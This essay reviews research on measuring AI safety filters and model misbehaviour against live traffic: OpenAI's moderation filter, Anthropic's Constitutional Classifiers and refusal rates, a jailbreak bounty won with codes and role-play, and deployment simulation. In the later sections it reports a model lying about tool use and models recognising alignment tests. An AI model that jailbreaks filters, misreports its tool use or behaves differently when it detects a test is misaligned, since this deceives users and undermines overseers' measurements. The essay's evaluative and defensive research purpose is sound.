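*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2023) describes the filter that OpenAI used in 2022 to detect sexual, hateful, violent and harassing text, as well as text about self-harm. Models trained on public datasets did badly on OpenAI's traffic. The public texts were usually short and often came from Twitter or Wikipedia, while live inputs were much longer and often included worked examples for the model to imitate. The datasets also defined the categories differently. One version of the filter gave high hate scores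 to any text containing "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets. Shortcuts like this may also be why prompt filters fail on held-out datasets.

Random samples of live traffic contain few examples of rare content, so OpenAI trained its content filter with active learning, in which the current model helps choose the inputs that people label next. The team picked some inputs at random, to keep part of the training data close to the real mix. It picked others because they scored high in some category or near 0.5, where the model was least certain. In each of three test rounds, the team scored 500,000 live inputs and picked about 2,000 for labelling. Undesired content made up 3.4% of the inputs picked at random and about 40% of those picked by active learning. For self-harm, the shares were 0.09% and 1.85%, or about 2 and 37 examples per round. Active learning improved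 the filter more than random selection did in every category.

The team also generated text for categories with too few real examples. GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote posts about self-harm from prompts that specified the narrator, the time and the writing level. Templates such as "[subject] is selfish" produced hateful sentences when the subject was a group of people, and harmless ones when it was an object such as a black blanket. This contrast should keep the filter from treating "black" as a sign of hate. But the filter got worse when the team generated twice as many examples as it had labelled ones and took each label from the prompt instead of from a person.

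### Domain-adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training makes use of live inputs that nobody has labelled. Like Fomin's version, it adds no attacks. It tries to make the network represent labelled and live texts alike, so that what it learns from one applies to the other. One part of the network, the extractor $f_z$, turns a text into a list of numbers, from which a classifier predicts the categories. A third part, the critic $f_d$, turns the same list into a single number. Training pulls in two directions:

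1. The critic learns to make its average output as different as possible for labelled texts and live texts.
2. The extractor learns to shrink that difference, while still giving the classifier what it needs to label the labelled texts correctly.

With $s$ for the labelled source texts, $t$ for live texts and $L_c$ for the classification loss, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta_z,\theta_c}\Big\{L_c + \lambda \max_{\theta_d}\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\,f_d(f_z(x)) - \mathbb{E}_{t}\,f_d(f_z(x))\,\big|\Big\}$$

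where $\theta_z$, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_d$ are the parameters of the extractor, classifier and critic, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. A critic could widen the gap simply by multiplying all its outputs, so the team kept each of its weights between −0.01 and 0.01.

Markov and colleagues tested the method at three stages. They started with about 90,000 public examples, added 69,000 curated synthetic ones, and then added 60,000 labelled live ones. The domain-adversarial versions also used 100,000 unlabelled live inputs. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve on live inputs. A score of 1 means the filter ranks every undesired text above every harmless one. The last column averages the published scores.

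| Training data | Method | Hateful | Self-harm | Graphic violence | All eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Ordinary | 0.417 | 0.063 | 0.165 | 0.38 |
| Public | Domain-adversarial | 0.491 | 0.281 | 0.453 | 0.53 |
| Public and synthetic | Ordinary | 0.551 | 0.086 | 0.093 | 0.46 |
| Public and synthetic | Domain-adversarial | 0.476 | 0.296 | 0.507 | 0.53 |
| Public, synthetic and live | Ordinary | 0.843 | 0.621 | 0.443 | 0.71 |
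| Public, synthetic and live | Domain-adversarial | 0.818 | 0.632 | 0.533 | 0.73 |

Under ordinary training, the synthetic examples raised the average score from 0.38 to 0.46, so training on them did transfer to natural inputs, though the score for graphic violence fell. Adding slightly fewer labelled live examples then raised the average to 0.71. With domain-adversarial training, the synthetic examples made no difference on average. That method helped most when the team had no labelled live data, and with such data it slightly lowered the score for hateful content. This may be why Fomin's related method did so little for prompt filters, although Fomin had no live traffic to match.

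The team did not train a filter on public and live data without the synthetic examples, so the synthetic data may have contributed nothing by the last stage. Scores for the rarest categories are also uncertain because the test set had about 5,500 live inputs, and a random sample of that size would contain only about five cases of self-harm.

### Two refusal rates from Anthropic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters that Anthropic trained mainly on synthetic text. One checks what users type and the other checks what the model writes, and both block detailed information about weapons. A language model wrote requests and answers for each category in a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A program then augmented them by translating them, paraphrasing them or recasting them as known jailbreaks. Contractors supplied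 additional harmless queries, and the team used no live traffic for this harmless set.

A prototype filter refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Paid testers attacked this version for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all forbidden questions. Because the prototype refused so much, that result is weak evidence of what a usable filter would withstand. An improved version, developed with more detailed descriptions of harmless content, more kinds of augmentation and reset alarm thresholds, raised refusals on live traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. These changes were made together, so the drop in refusals doesn't show how much augmentation contributed. In a separate experiment, more kinds of augmentation generally improved detection, but the test attacks were also artificial.

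Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a rate of 0.05% for a new design. A very cheap classifier reads the model's internal state during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a stronger one, which reads both sides of the conversation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the result as an 87% drop from the original system, but the two figures measure different things:

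| | 2025 figure | 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% |
| What it counts | Increase in refusals over the same model without filters | All queries the filter flagged |
| Sample | 5,000 random conversations | One month of queries |
| Forbidden topics | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Protected model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

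The 2025 figure leaves out conversations that Claude would have refused anyway and covers fewer topics, both of which lower it. But a conversation may contain many queries, each of which could trigger a refusal, and this raises the figure. The figure is also imprecise, since 0.38% of 5,000 conversations is only 19. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the increase was not statistically significant.

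Other published figures make the improvement look much larger or smaller. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to all four kinds of weapon, it refused about 1.74% of live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older design. The drop to 0.05% is 97%, 87% or 32%, depending on the starting figure. The 32% figure is the fairest comparison of the three, because one team calculated both rates and both filters covered the same topics.

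Their table also lists an intermediate design that refused only 0.036%. The final design refused slightly more but seemed harder to attack: one serious weakness was found in 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the intermediate design. Such small counts could easily differ by chance. The final design's main clear advantage is that it needs about an eighth of the computation.

### Refusals and attacks per million exchanges

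If a service handles a million exchanges and each headline figure is the share it refuses, it refuses 3,800 exchanges at 0.38% and 500 at 0.05%. If one exchange in 100,000 is an attack (an invented figure), ten of the million are attacks. Even a filter that caught all ten would be wrong in 3,790 of the 3,800 refusals, or 490 of the 500.

In general, if a share $s$ of exchanges are attacks, the filter catches a share $r$ of them and it refuses a share $f$ of all exchanges, then

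$$\text{share of refusals that are attacks} = \frac{r\,s}{f}$$

With $r = 0.95$, 1.9% of alarms are correct at the lower refusal rate and 0.25% at the higher one. On a test set where half the inputs are attacks, the same filter at the lower rate, catching 95% of attacks and flagging 0.05% of harmless inputs, would be right in more than 99.9% of its alarms, solely because the mix of inputs is different.

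By the same arithmetic, if augmentation raised detection of real attacks from 60% to 95%, the filter would stop 3.5 more attacks per million exchanges. If augmentation also raised the refusal rate by 0.01 percentage points, the filter would refuse about 97 more harmless exchanges, or 28 for each extra attack stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Sharma and colleagues also found that refusals rose more noticeably for harmless questions about chemistry.

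At this attack rate, 5,000 random conversations would probably contain no attacks, so a sample of that size can measure false alarms but not detection. The evidence on detection comes from synthetic attacks, and the improved 2025 filter stopped over 95% of them. Anthropic ran a test closer to real attacks in February 2025, when it offered the public a prize for breaking the filter. Nobody got answers to all eight forbidden questions in the first five days. Four participants did over the next two days, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The methods that worked included familiar ones such as codes and role-play.

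The 339 participants had an automatic grader that told them when they had succeeded, which a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged throughout, whereas in ordinary operation it could respond to new attacks. The result therefore can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, but it shows that determined people could get past the filter within a week even though it blocked 95% of synthetic attacks.

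### Replaying past conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI introduced to estimate, before release, how often a new model will misbehave in use:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
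2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use another model to count the known kinds.
4. After release, make the same counts on live traffic and compare them with the forecast.

OpenAI applied the method to four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment and lying about tool use. For comparison, it used its "challenging prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Both sets are natural inputs, but OpenAI selected them differently. The result therefore concerns selection for difficulty, as in ImageNet-A, and does not provide direct evidence about crafted text.

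Selecting challenging prompts greatly raises the measured rates. GPT-5 produced harassing content on 24.1% of the relevant challenging prompts, about 750 times its rate in live replies (32 per 100,000). The challenging prompts were also a poor guide to whether a new model was better or worse than the last. In the 13 cases where a live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly in 7 (54%), while the simulation did so in 12 (92%). For example, help with violent wrongdoing became rarer in live replies with GPT-5.1, as the simulation had predicted, but the score on challenging prompts got worse.

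The difference is smaller than it looks from the percentages. Three of the baseline's six misses were ties, because no model failed any of the challenging prompts about extremism. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the baseline in 16.

The rates themselves were harder to predict. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, but some errors were far larger. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2. In a preregistered test, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation did better on the rates that changed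 most, but nobody knows before release which those will be.

Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 to separate errors caused by the simulation from errors caused by changes in users' conversations between one model and the next. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live service, such as how tools behaved. With a perfect simulation, the changes in conversations would have produced an error of at most about a factor of 2.5. Past traffic was therefore a reasonable guide to ordinary use over a few months.

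### How often models recognise a test

Williams and colleagues also measured how easily a model can recognise a test by giving GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asking whether each came from real use or a test. It classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, 5.12% of simulated ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from each of six groups of conventional tests. By the earlier formula for telling two distributions apart, some kind of transcript must be at least 93 percentage points more common in the conventional tests than in real use. The rates for simulated and real conversations differed by only about a quarter of a point, though a better detector might find a larger difference.

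The detector seemed to rely on obvious cues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Being able to identify a test when asked is different from considering the possibility unprompted. The idea that it might be in an alignment test came up in GPT-5.2's written reasoning in 26.8% of runs designed to tempt it into scheming, 1.2% of tests for cheating on tasks, and 0.018% of real conversations.

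Tasks that involve many software tools are harder to simulate, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. OpenAI had another language model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a detector that saw a real and a simulated run side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, after OpenAI gave the simulating model the original conversation, the code files, records of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. By this test, simulated inputs can apparently come very close to real ones when the model that generates them can draw on detailed records of real use.

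### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. Five OpenAI models each wrote new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. The rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies were typically within a factor of about three of the rates in live traffic, with a correlation of 0.65.

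WildChat's inputs are natural, but they are old and come mostly from brief chats. On the models that both studies covered, Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent traffic. The errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tool use than for other kinds.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared models from several companies by having GPT-5.4 judge their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations meant to bring out serious misconduct. The two methods ranked the same model higher in 53 of 55 pairs, so crafted conversations did about as well as real ones for ranking finished models. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mostly measure general quality, since ordinary failures can strongly affect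 Petri's overall score. The image models showed that two tests can rank models alike even when training for one does nothing for the other.

### Gaps in the live evidence

In nearly all of this work, a company measured its own product using data that outsiders cannot check, and OpenAI's models did the grading. Both companies published unwelcome results, including a failed prediction and a broken filter, but they also chose what to measure and which traffic to include. OpenAI's study of chat traffic left out business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to share their data. People who plan to misuse a model may be more common in the excluded traffic.

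OpenAI's simulation replays old conversations, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Replaying also can't show how an attacker would adapt to a new model, because the attacker's recorded messages were replies to the old one.

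Almost none of these studies test models trained with and without crafted examples on the same live inputs. OpenAI's 2022 filter study comes closest. Cunningham and colleagues measured several designs on live traffic, but used synthetic data to train all of them. They suggest that training data closer to live traffic might produce better filters, and leave this to future work.

A company could test whether augmentation helps without exposing users to an untested filter. Cunningham and colleagues obtained their 0.05% figure from a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores live traffic but blocks nothing. A company could run two filters this way on the same traffic, one trained with augmentation and one without, and people would need to label only the exchanges that one flagged and the other did not. If each filter flags 0.05% of traffic, people would label at most 1,000 exchanges per million.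 If there are ten attacks per million exchanges, even raising detection from 60% to 95% would catch only three or four more attacks per million, so the test would have to cover tens of millions of exchanges.
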